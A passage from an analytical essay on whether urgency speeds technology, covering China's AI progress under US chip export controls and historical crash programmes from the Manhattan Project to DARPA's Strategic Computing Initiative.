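A sevenfold gap gives a lag of six to nine months, the same as Wang's estimate. The match is partly luck, because all these figures are rough and a country's total capacity isn't the same as the size of its largest training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single run, since a company with few chips can still gather enough for one good model. The shortage would then lead to fewer experiments and slower service.

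The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers' methods and data are as good as the Americans'. If their software were a year behind, a sevenfold compute gap would produce a lag of about 13 months. So the compute gap can explain why China is behind, but not how its developers kept their software so close to the best in the world.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. A small routing network sends each token through a few groups of parameters, called experts, so each token uses only 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate (6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens). Using every parameter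 for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations, but it would probably also have produced a somewhat better model, so the true saving is smaller.

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation required for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Chan discusses two Chinese methods for reducing this computation. DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a quick first pass to pick out the earlier tokens that matter, then compares the current token fully with only those. If it selects 2,000 tokens, the last token of a 100,000-token document needs 2,000 full comparisons instead of nearly 100,000. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, developed a form of linear attention that replaces most of the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size.

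DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Chips can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second, but rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. It then published its methods and the model's weights. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a very similar design in 2025, which spared it many experiments. This kind of sharing most helps developers who have few chips for experiments.

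DeepSeek's technical report estimates that training V3 once cost $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the additional training that produced R1. Many people therefore erred in concluding from V3 that a frontier model costs $6 million, and comparing the figure with an American company's annual budget is also a mistake. A fairer comparison is with another training run, such as Grok 4's, which cost $490 million and used about 150 times as much compute. Grok 4 also came out seven months later and was more capable.

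### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers efficient

The most popular explanation for China's good software is that the controls forced its developers to be clever. The controls did influence DeepSeek's engineering. The H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100, so DeepSeek wrote special low-level code to keep its chips calculating while data was in transit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Chinese companies have also adapted by processing many users' requests together and by using separate machines for reading a prompt and writing the answer.

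But Mertens and colleagues did not find that Chinese models were unusually good for the compute they used, as they should have been if scarcity had made their developers more efficient. Their efficiency estimate was lower for DeepSeek than for OpenAI or Anthropic. The estimates are too uncertain to prove that DeepSeek was less efficient, but they suggest that American companies also had plenty of reason to save compute. Google researchers, for example, were working on mixture-of-experts language models by 2017, long before anyone restricted chip sales.

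The shortage of chips has also directly held Chinese labs back. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. David Feith, who favours strict controls, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called access to chips their main constraint. The controls seem to have changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that they made Chinese AI better than it would have been with more chips.

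### Following the leader

Reaching a level of capability takes less compute after someone else has already reached it. If software improves threefold a year, matching a nine-month-old frontier model takes 44% of the compute its developer used. If software improves tenfold a year, it takes 18%. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

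A lab that is behind can also learn from the leader's results what is possible. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, so DeepSeek had to work out how to train such a model, but it already knew the idea was worth spending chips on.

This explanation accounts well for a gap that stays small without closing, but less well for a Chinese model coming first. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, topped a global ranking for programming agents. One ranking doesn't represent the whole frontier, but a company couldn't top it by reproducing a model from the year before.

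### Learning from American models

Distillation gives a follower much more than the knowledge that something works. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now Z.AI). The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid who the customer was. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

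The advisory gives little evidence for the word "core", and some of its details can't be right. It lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025 as well. The original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous, can't have got their abilities from those eight models.

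Billions of distilled tokens are also a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion in V3's training text, but they can still matter, because a few worked solutions to hard problems can teach a model more than a great many web pages. They would add little to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which the agencies say leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. By using them, DeepSeek would have avoided the research and compute that American companies had needed to make those answers good.

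Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The agencies accept that it is generally legitimate, but complain that the six companies evaded regional restrictions and broke the terms of use. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American companies also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, whose models appear throughout the advisory, has urged the government to act against distillation and tighten chip controls, both of which would hurt its competitors.

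Distillation probably explains much of how Chinese developers have kept up in programming and reasoning since 2025. It can't explain V3's efficient design, because a model's answers don't reveal its architecture.

### Chips from elsewhere

Unlike the other explanations for China's progress, smuggling and renting chips doesn't involve better software. It makes the compute gap smaller than one would estimate from Huawei's output.

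Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about four weeks, but the sum is nearly half of what Horinger has cost so far. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutes.

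Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes how ByteDance used a data centre in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore. That single contract provided about 5,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or 6% of Horinger's. Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to the practice, and by August 2026 a US agency was reviewing how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

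Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that foreign companies also run Chinese open-weight models on their own Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer can therefore gain users around the world without using its own scarce chips to serve them, though it may earn little from those users.

Smuggled and rented compute may account for much of the difference between the 25-fold gap in chip output and the sevenfold gap in national capacity, but nobody has a reliable total for it. The two figures also measure different things, since the first compares one year's production by two companies, and Nvidia sells its chips worldwide.

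### Which view predicted this

The inputs view was most accurate about the size of the gap. Its proponents would have expected a country with much less compute to trail by months or a year, and China does. Although the Chinese government has treated the problem as urgent for four years, Huawei still has no chip that matches Nvidia's, because the machines needed to make one are not for sale to China and are very hard to build.

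The commercial and state-rivalry views did better at explaining how developers reacted. If Chinese developers had accepted the compute they were allowed to buy, China would be further behind. Instead they rented chips in Norway, redesigned their models and, if the US agencies are right, bought American models' answers through resellers. They must have wanted the result badly to go to that trouble. It is unclear from this case whether they feared losing customers or wanted to serve the state, since both motives would lead to the same behaviour.

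As an experiment, though, it has serious flaws. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first controls and raised demand for AI in both countries. The controls also changed the institutional pressure, which the experiment needs to hold constant, by giving China's government a reason to build up its own chip industry. And Chinese companies might have bought far less compute than American ones even without controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is about nine times as much per company per year. The controls may explain part of the difference, since companies have less reason to raise money for chips they can't buy.

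Chinese developers read American research and learn from American models, and American developers read DeepSeek's papers. China's pace under the export controls therefore depends on how fast the United States moves, and comparing the two countries can't show how quickly either would have advanced alone.

The rule of November 2026 could provide a cleaner test, because it restricts rented compute from a known date while the pressure on Chinese developers stays high. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals days earlier and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. If the lag grows during 2027, lost compute will be the obvious explanation, but Chinese developers may also lose training data that year, because the September advisory urged American companies to detect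 distillation and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected offenders.

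## Crash programmes that succeeded

It will take a year or more to see how the loss of rented chips affects Chinese developers, but the outcomes of many earlier races are known. Several of these races were crash programmes, which are large, urgent projects that accept high cost and waste to reach a set technical goal sooner. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, the Moon landing and the Covid-19 vaccines. They are good evidence about AI only if urgency produced results much sooner, and if AI resembles them in the ways that made this possible.

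### Building the atomic bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. The United States tested a bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the American government had no serious involvement until October 1939, spent only $15 million over the next three years, and then spent more than 100 times as much in the last three. The total was $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. At its peak in 1944, the programme took 0.4% of American GDP and employed about 125,000 people.

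Fear of Germany alone did not produce the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in August 1939, but a badly run committee then controlled the work for three years. In 1941 British scientists sent the committee a report on how to build a bomb, and its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then argued in Washington for a much larger programme. The United States entered the war that December, and General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942, 34 months before the first bomb test.

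When Groves took over, physicists already understood fission and had discovered plutonium, though nobody had yet sustained a chain reaction. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, took 80% of the project's money, and scientific work took only 8%. Ord warns that these figures understate how much the scientists mattered, because money could buy more construction workers but not many more first-rate physicists during the war.

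Groves's team didn't know which method would work, so it tried several at once. One kind of bomb used uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it took enormous plants. The other used plutonium, which was cheaper to make but needed a much harder design, with explosives crushing a ball of metal from all sides at once. If each of n routes has the same independent chance p of being ready in time, then

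chance that at least one is ready = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each route has a 60% chance of success, trying two raises the chance that at least one works to 84%, and trying three raises it to 94%. The third route may cost as much as the first, but it adds only 10 percentage points. Few companies would pay for a third route, but a government that feared losing a war might.

Both the uranium and plutonium routes worked, and the United States dropped one bomb of each kind on Japan, three days apart. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, so plutonium alone would have been far cheaper, but nobody could have known this in 1942. Ord suggests that if the scientists had foreseen how hard the plutonium bomb would be to design, they might have abandoned that route.

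### The price of an earlier date

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the schedule was the main reason the bomb cost so much. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, points out that the project chose to save time over money whenever it had to choose. He also proposes a general rule, that the cost of any particular advance falls exponentially as the years pass:

cost after t years = cost now ÷ fᵗ

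Here f is the factor by which the cost falls each year. Barak doesn't estimate it. If f were 2, a bomb that costs $1.8 billion today would cost $225 million in three years, so a government that couldn't wait would pay eight times as much to have it three years sooner.

The history of the gas centrifuge supports him. Centrifuges can separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The Americans tried them early in the war, but settled on a basic design too quickly, ran into trouble and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the new machines were about 50 times as efficient as the methods used at Oak Ridge. A slower programme might have discovered this before building the Oak Ridge plants.

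But costs do not fall just because time passes. Barak notes that many countries later built bombs, or came close, for much less. Those countries knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had spent $1.83 billion to find out. The United States also published a long technical report three days after it bombed Nagasaki, and Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of secret documents, which by common estimates saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The Manhattan Project therefore caused part of the later fall in cost, and costs would have fallen more slowly if everyone had waited.

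Barak thinks that without the project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in more than one country at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, both after Hiroshima had removed any doubt that the effort would succeed. Without that assurance, they would probably have taken longer, so a delay of five to ten years is plausible, though nobody can check it.

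### The rival that had mostly stopped

Germany started a secret nuclear programme in April 1939, before the Americans had one. Its physicists worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, and in April 1942 they got more neutrons out of a test reactor than they put in, three months before the Americans did. The result was a good reason to ask for a much larger programme, but the physicists didn't, and the government gave the work a lower priority that year.

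Germany could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it was short of scientists, because half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated, and some were working for the Allies. German scientists also measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

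Pressure speeds up a project only if the people in charge expect it to finish in time. Being at war may even have slowed the German nuclear programme, because a bomb that would take three or four years seemed likely to come too late to affect the outcome, while tanks and aircraft were needed at once. The Soviet Union similarly cut back its nuclear work after Germany invaded in 1941.

The Americans knew almost none of this. Ord is surprised that they and the British spied so little on the German programme, given how much they feared it. Many scientists joined the American project because they believed they were racing Hitler, and this belief made them hurry just as a real race would have. Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing". Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew, because it would have been so dangerous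 for Hitler alone to have the bomb.

In the late 1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had only four, when the United States had about 40. American fears about China could speed up AI in the same way, whether or not China is racing.

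### Radar and the wider war effort

The bomb was one of many projects. From 1940 to 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. They covered radar, mass-produced penicillin, jet propulsion and malaria drugs, among other work. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

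Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, examined whether this burst of spending had a lasting effect. They divided American invention into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD research. They then followed the clusters from 1930 to 1970 with an equation of this form:

log(patents) = b × log(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + remainder

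The cluster effect controls for places that always produced more patents, and the year effect for national ups and downs. The value of b can change from year to year. Before 1940 it was close to zero, so clusters that later got a lot of OSRD money were growing no faster than the rest. They pulled ahead after the war, when doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

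In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war. They fell when it ended, then climbed to more than ten times their pre-war level by 1965. New companies moved in or started up near the old laboratories. The lasting growth did not depend on continued government funding, and the inventors and companies that had worked for OSRD do not account for it.

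Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other places, since inventors could have moved to Massachusetts from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their method measures the widening gap between clusters, not the total gain. They also found that American patenting in OSRD's fields rose relative to foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a national gain. But the comparison was mainly with Britain and France, which were recovering from heavy wartime damage.

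The time the war saved is harder to measure. In a 1946 account, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ran the radar laboratory, estimated that five years had brought 25 years' worth of progress, but it was judging its own work. OSRD also relied on earlier science. *Crisis Innovation* (2022), by Gross and Sampat, quotes James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, as saying that research in a crisis must draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". The paper also reports that wartime secrecy discouraged companies from building on one another's inventions, because the government withheld more than half of new patents in some sensitive fields.

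### Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress created NASA the next year, and in May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. *Moonshot*, a working paper by Kantor and Whalley (2023), reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of federal spending. The Moon programme employed more than 400,000 people, including contractors. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

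Apollo may be the case in which pressure saved the most time, perhaps bringing the Moon landing forward by decades. A Moon landing had no customers, and it is hard to see who would have paid for one in the 1960s without the rivalry with the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending fell after the United States won, and it has been 1% or less since 1975. No other country has yet landed a person on the Moon.

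The American space programme did much less for the rest of the economy. NASA hired the most capable companies, so Kantor and Whalley had to separate the growth it caused from growth in places that were already doing well. They used declassified CIA reports to list the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in them. Those industries were well placed to win NASA contracts for reasons unrelated to NASA's own choices. The researchers compared their growth with that of other industries up to 1992.

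Employment and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35–50%, but neither their neighbours nor other industries in the same county gained. In the published version of *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) conclude that the programme had "only modest economic effects". According to Florida State University (2026), each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending. Companies grew without becoming much more productive. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that the programme combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas".

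The estimates cover manufacturing and leave out NASA's own research centres and the universities it funded, so they probably miss some benefits. Even so, they differ sharply from the results for OSRD. Kantor attributes this to Apollo being applied engineering, which spreads less than basic science, but OSRD's work was mostly applied too. The choice of technology may matter more, because radar research produced electronics with many civilian uses, while Moon rockets were useful to few companies. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a county can produce more patents without its factories becoming more productive.

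### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read the 3 billion chemical units of human DNA, allows a more direct test because a rival appeared halfway through. The project began in October 1990 and was expected to finish in 2005. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* says the project had little competition until 1998, when the geneticist Craig Venter announced that his new company, later named Celera, would do the same job in three years.

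Scientists in the public project replied that Venter's company, Celera, would produce, at best, a rough draft full of holes. Smaglik (1998), in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, reports that within months they promised a "working draft" of their own by the end of 2001, about when Celera planned to finish, and the complete sequence by 2003. In May 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up again, to 2000. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Timeline*, the project celebrated its first billion units in November 1999 and reached its second four months later.

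The Human Genome Project and Celera announced their draft genomes at the White House on 26 June 2000. The date was partly political. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* describes how the White House pressed the project's leaders to settle their differences with Celera as an election approached.

The new rival clearly changed the timetable, but it may not have saved the whole two years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* notes that the project had already revised its first plan in 1993 because of "unexpected progress", and that it completed its genetic map a year early in 1994. By October 1998 it had met all the main goals of its second plan. A project that kept running ahead of schedule might well have finished before 2005 without competition.

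Celera's clearest effect was on the draft, which came about 18 months earlier than the public project had planned in October 1998. The finished sequence came out in April 2003, as that plan had predicted, so hurrying the draft did not bring the final result any sooner. Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in structural biology, where racing teams published sooner and others did more of the careful work later. The early draft was still valuable because researchers looking for a particular gene could use it at once.

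Celera also had a late entrant's advantage, since its plan used data that the public project had generated.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The United States authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 11 months later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

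Much of the scientific work was older than the virus. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs a person's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Early synthetic mRNA caused dangerous inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduced this reaction. By 2017, other researchers working on MERS, a related virus, had found how to hold the key protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Vaccine designers could therefore start within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020.

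Urgency mostly sped up the later work of testing and manufacturing Covid-19 vaccines. A company normally completes one stage of testing before paying for the next, and builds up production only once it expects approval. In 2020 companies overlapped the stages and manufactured doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Governments reduced the companies' risk by promising to buy doses. The United States agreed in July to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. It paid some other companies in advance for development and manufacturing, so taxpayers would have lost the money if those vaccines had failed.

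Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, also copied the Manhattan Project's approach of trying several routes at once. It backed six vaccines of three types. The Sanofi and GSK vaccine produced too weak a response in older people and fell far behind, even though the government had offered up to $2.1 billion for it. The delay made little difference to the date of the first vaccine, because the two mRNA vaccines worked.

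The pandemic itself sped up the vaccine trials, for a reason unrelated to motivation. A trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare those who got the vaccine with those who did not, and this happened quickly in late 2020 because infections were so common. Still, the first large deliveries would probably have come many months later without advance purchases and early manufacturing. The vaccines also depended on earlier work on mRNA, and no amount of money could have produced an mRNA vaccine within the year if that work had not been done.

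### How AI differs

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina list the conditions that made the bomb possible. The basic science was ready, the problem was narrow and clear, the best experts were in one place, money was nearly unlimited, and those involved were terrified of failing. The vaccine programme also met most of these conditions, although its experts worked for competing companies. Apollo met most of them too, if fear of embarrassment counts as fear of failure.

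They doubted that AI would get funding on this scale, but four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about 2% of American GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak and almost three times NASA's. In 1942 the American government could increase its spending on the bomb a hundredfold because it had spent so little before. The same increase in AI spending would be impossible now, since it would take twice the country's annual output. If a crash programme means huge, urgent spending, the AI industry already has one.

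Barak's rule suggests how little extra money might buy. If software improves threefold a year and a dollar keeps buying 1.49 times as much computing power each year, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. If software improves tenfold, the cost falls about 15-fold. The time that a larger budget saves is

years saved = log(increase in budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

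Doubling the budget for a training run would therefore bring its result forward by three to six months, and multiplying it by ten would save 10 to 18 months. This assumes the developer can get the extra chips, which would be difficult if the whole industry tried to do so at once. It also assumes that costs fall regardless of what developers spend, although much of the fall comes from research the same companies pay for.

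The earlier programmes also had a fixed goal, and everyone could see when a bomb had exploded or astronauts had reached the Moon. This let managers work backwards from the goal, decide which problems to solve and stop when they had finished. AI developers have no agreed finishing point, so each success leads to another, more expensive model. They can predict roughly how much a larger training run will lower a model's loss, but in 2023 Barak thought it was much harder to predict what future systems would be able to do than it had been to estimate the power of a bomb. A crash programme might work better if a government set a narrower target, such as a model that finds flaws in a particular kind of software.

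Finally, one government paid for the bomb and owned everything the project learned. It could support several methods, move scientists from one to another and make the British and American teams share their results. Rival AI companies also make several attempts at once, but most of them use transformers, train on similar data and keep their best methods secret. The formula for parallel routes assumes that one attempt can succeed where another fails. If five companies try nearly the same thing, they may all get stuck at the same point, and their combined chance of success is then not much better than one company's.

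## Programmes where urgency was not enough, and progress without it

People remember the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Covid-19 vaccines because they worked. Suppose governments launched 20 urgent programmes, five reached their goals, and historians wrote mainly about those five. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that urgency works, even if all five would have succeeded at an ordinary pace. Correcting this selection bias requires studying urgent programmes that missed their goals, and advances that no government was trying to hurry.

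### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a project to build what it called the fifth generation of computers. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their components, from vacuum tubes to microchips. The new machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge and infer what a user wanted.

The project chose logic programming. The programmer gives the computer facts ("Aiko is Ken's mother") and rules ("a parent's mother is a grandmother"), and the computer deduces what follows, so the programmer doesn't have to write out every step of a calculation. A workstation of the time could make about 100,000 of these deductions, or logical inferences, per second. The project aimed for 100 million to a billion per second by having many processors follow different lines of deduction at once.

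The Fifth Generation project was small for one that frightened so many people. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* reports that the engineers built five parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* gives their speed as 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. But hardly anyone wanted the machines. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report from June 1992 that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.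 Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, acknowledged that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals".

Foreign researchers who evaluated the project that year disagreed about why. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, blamed its inflexibility. Starting in 1985, the computer industry moved from specialised to general-purpose machines, which improved so quickly that special hardware for logic lost its appeal, but the project kept to its plan. Shapiro (1992) thought the engineers had met their technical goals but written their applications without users who needed them. The applications therefore showed that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

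Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, replies that the project had no alternative to logic when it began, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics apply the wrong test, since the project was meant to do basic research for the world and not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Their point is partly fair, because the project published its work and welcomed foreign visitors from the start. But Shapiro admits that supporters had expected commercial applications to be well under way by 1992.

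The AI researcher John McCarthy had identified the main difficulty nine years earlier, in Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He predicted that the parallel machines would probably succeed, because building them was ordinary engineering. But he thought that giving a computer common sense would "require fundamental scientific discoveries which cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

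### The American response

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. It cost slightly more than $1 billion over the next decade, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA wanted machines that could run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. It also promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says these three projects were intended to appeal to the armed services.

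Fear of Japan helped the programme get funding, but it was only one of four causes that Roland and Shiman identify. DARPA's researchers also believed that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress. President Reagan was increasing military spending, and two DARPA managers, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, worked well together to plan and sell the idea. Researchers used Japan to argue for more funding, but the rival they described was largely imaginary, since the Japanese project had about 40 engineers in 1983. By the end of the decade the American lead in AI had grown.

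DARPA never got the thinking machine it wanted. Tree shadows, patched asphalt and low sunlight glinting off the road confused the vision system of the Army's eight-ton self-driving vehicle. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

The AI side of the programme depended most on expert systems, which apply rules written down from interviews with human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes the book's figures. The 475 rules in MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken 20 person-years to write, and DARPA wanted systems with 30,000. At that rate, one such system would take about 1,260 person-years. DARPA hoped better tools would make this much quicker, but large sets of rules turned out to be unmanageable, and faster computers did not help.

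Other parts of the programme did well. By late 1989 a speech system called Sphinx could recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. DARPA also paid for a service that made chips cheaply from students' and researchers' own designs, and it supported early computers with thousands of processors. A planning program called DART helped the Army move troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Its supporters said it was worth more than all the programme's spending on AI, though that estimate is generous because much of the saving came from the size of the war.

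Roland and Shiman describe at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long, and conclude that DARPA developed good components but failed to connect them. *ARPA and SCI* replies that better managers would have changed little, because the technology was not ready. The programme's results favour that explanation. Speech, vision and expert systems had the same sponsor and the same turnover of managers, yet speech met its targets and the other two did not. Roland and Shiman come close to agreeing when they write that the programme "went where the technology allowed".

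DARPA may also have chosen the wrong technology. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had spent its billion dollars on networking. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Web ran on the internet, which DARPA had already funded for years. But it suggests that a cheap invention can matter more than an expensive programme once the infrastructure exists.

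### How far the hardware fell short

AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that recognises objects in photographs, was the first network of its kind to beat all other methods by a wide margin on a large test. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Dividing that number by the speed of an earlier computer gives the time that computer would have needed, which helps show whether it was fast enough to be practical. The same calculation can be done for DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

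| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet | Time to train DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX minicomputer, common in laboratories in 1983 | 1 million | 16,000 years | 100 billion years |
| Cray X-MP, a leading supercomputer in 1983 | 400 million | 40 years | 260 million years |
| Strategic Computing's target | 10 billion | 19 months | 10 million years |
| Connection Machine CM-5, the fastest listed in June 1993 | 60 billion | 3 months | 1.7 million years |

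These times are optimistic. They treat one instruction as one arithmetic operation, assume every machine runs at full speed, and ignore limits on memory. They also cover only one training run, but researchers need many to find out what works.

In 1983, more urgency could not have closed the computing gap. A Cray X-MP cost more than $10 million, so a hundred of them would have used up the Strategic Computing Initiative's whole budget, and nobody knew how to train one network on a hundred supercomputers. By 1993 this was less clear. The CM-5, built by a company that DARPA had supported, could in principle have trained AlexNet in a few months, although very few researchers could have had one to themselves for that long.

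Data was scarce as well as chips. *ARPA and SCI* paraphrases Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's inventors, as saying that neural networks had failed earlier because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and some details of the training method were wrong. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar design to AlexNet's to read handwritten postcodes, using 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain nearly 100,000 times as many pixel values. Collecting that many images would have been close to impossible before people began putting their photographs on the web.

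But the basic method was available before the Strategic Computing Initiative ended. Also in 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University taught a small neural network to steer NavLab, a van used in DARPA's own research on self-driving vehicles. A bolder manager might then have moved money from expert systems to neural networks. That would probably have produced some results sooner, but data and affordable chips would still have been scarce.

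### The war on cancer

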